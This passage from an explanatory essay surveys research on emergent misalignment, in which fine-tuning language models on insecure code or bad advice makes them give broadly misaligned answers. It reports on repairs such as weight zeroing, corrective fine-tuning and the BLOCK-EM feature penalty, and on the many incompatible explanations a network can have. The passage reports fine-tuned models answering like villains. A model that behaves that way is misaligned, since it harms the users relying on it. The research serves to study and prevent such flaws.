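Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) had more success with weights in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They scored each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, which estimates the effect of setting it to zero. Before fine-tuning the model on harmful advice, they zeroed a sparse set of weights that mattered for misaligned answers but little for ordinary tasks. The model still learned the narrow behaviour but showed much less general misalignment, and weights chosen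 using one subject often worked for another. Orgad and colleagues claim only that these weights are necessary; keeping them and zeroing all the others would make the whole model collapse.

The smallest repair might not involve looking inside the model. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, although the original data had nothing to do with health. After longer training, the model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the health advice had mostly suppressed the general misalignment and left the learned tendency to write insecure code in place.

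In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be cautious about such quick repairs. They trained a Qwen model alternately on bad and good financial advice, and at first 40 good examples were enough to realign it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. This doesn't refute OpenAI's result, which used different data and a different model, but it shows that a superficial difference such as length can make a flaw look easy to repair.

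The origin of a flaw also becomes less definite once it includes the model's earlier training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations before fine-tuning can predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that strongly activates the features they had found, and got stories about villains, accounts of domination and a good deal of mockery. But fine-tuning on these pages, even after they had been tidied into questions and answers, never produced more than 4.6% misaligned answers, and at that rate a third of the answers were incoherent. When a language model wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, the rate reached 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for random pages, and the answers stayed mostly coherent. The pages may show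 where the model learned about villains, but they don't explain why it started to answer like one, and nobody knows whether the pages were in its training data.

### Several correct explanations of one network

Better experiments might eventually bring the five senses together, but even a single sense can lead to several locations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this in networks small enough to check every possibility. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

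There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". Someone explaining the network would want to know which method it uses and which neurons carry out each step. Méloux and colleagues tested the two usual ways of finding out:

1. They looked for circuits first. They ran every possible subset of neurons and connections as a separate network, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. Then they worked out which logical operations the neurons in each circuit could be performing.
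2. They started with a method of computing XOR and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input and checked that the output changed as the method predicted.

A search that started with circuits found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 possible interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. A second search started with only two methods and found 159 ways of matching them to neurons that passed every test. Both methods fitted the same network. Most of these explanations were incompatible, since they described different calculations or placed the same calculation in different neurons.

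As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the other search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had a unique match between a method and neurons, and none had a unique interpretation of a circuit. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

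These networks are tiny, and their tasks are easy. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as functions were added, up to four. A language model has far more to do, so it may have fewer alternative explanations, but it also has far more parts. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why it would.

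If a neural network made a systematic mistake, two engineers could probably trace it to different neurons, and both explanations could pass every test. In a program, they could settle the disagreement by reading which operations the code specifies. But a network's weights specify only multiplications and additions, and many different logical descriptions can fit the same arithmetic.

### When any of several locations will do

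Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that explanations needn't be unique to be useful. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Engineers could treat locations the same way, and accept one if it correctly predicts what happens when they intervene on new inputs.

Emergent misalignment shows that this standard can be demanding and still achievable. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) developed a method called BLOCK-EM, in the paper of the same name, to prevent the flaw during fine-tuning. Using a Llama model trained on bad financial advice, they selected 20 features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra cost:

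total cost = usual cost + λ × the sum, over the 20 features, of (harmful change from the original activation)²

A feature adds to the penalty only if its activation moves in the direction associated with misalignment. The penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% on six other kinds of harmful data, measured with questions that had not been used to choose the features. The model still learned the narrow task almost as well, and the share of incoherent answers rose by only 2.7 percentage points. Penalizing features chosen only for large changes in activation worked less well. If the 20 features were merely correlated with misalignment, they would probably have failed this test.

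The first 20 features were a useful location for the flaw in a short round of training, but they are not the only place it can be. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned despite the added penalty. This happened even when they froze all the later layers, and the same search found new features in the original layer that could now control misalignment. Blocking both sets of features kept it lower.

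A useful location can also give early warning. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data were bad, the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o was already more active, but Wang and colleagues' tests found no misaligned answers. With more bad data, the answers became misaligned too. The warning would be just as valuable if another set of features could also have given it.

This standard depends on which interventions and outputs the engineer tests. In the network with weights of 1 and 3, changing either *w*₁ to 0.67 or *w*₂ to 2 gives the correct output for every *x*, so there seems to be no reason to prefer either change. But suppose the network has a second output, *w*₁ × *x*, which is already correct. Changing *w*₂ does not affect this output, while changing *w*₁ reduces it by a third. An engineer who had checked only the first output could not have known which repair was safe.
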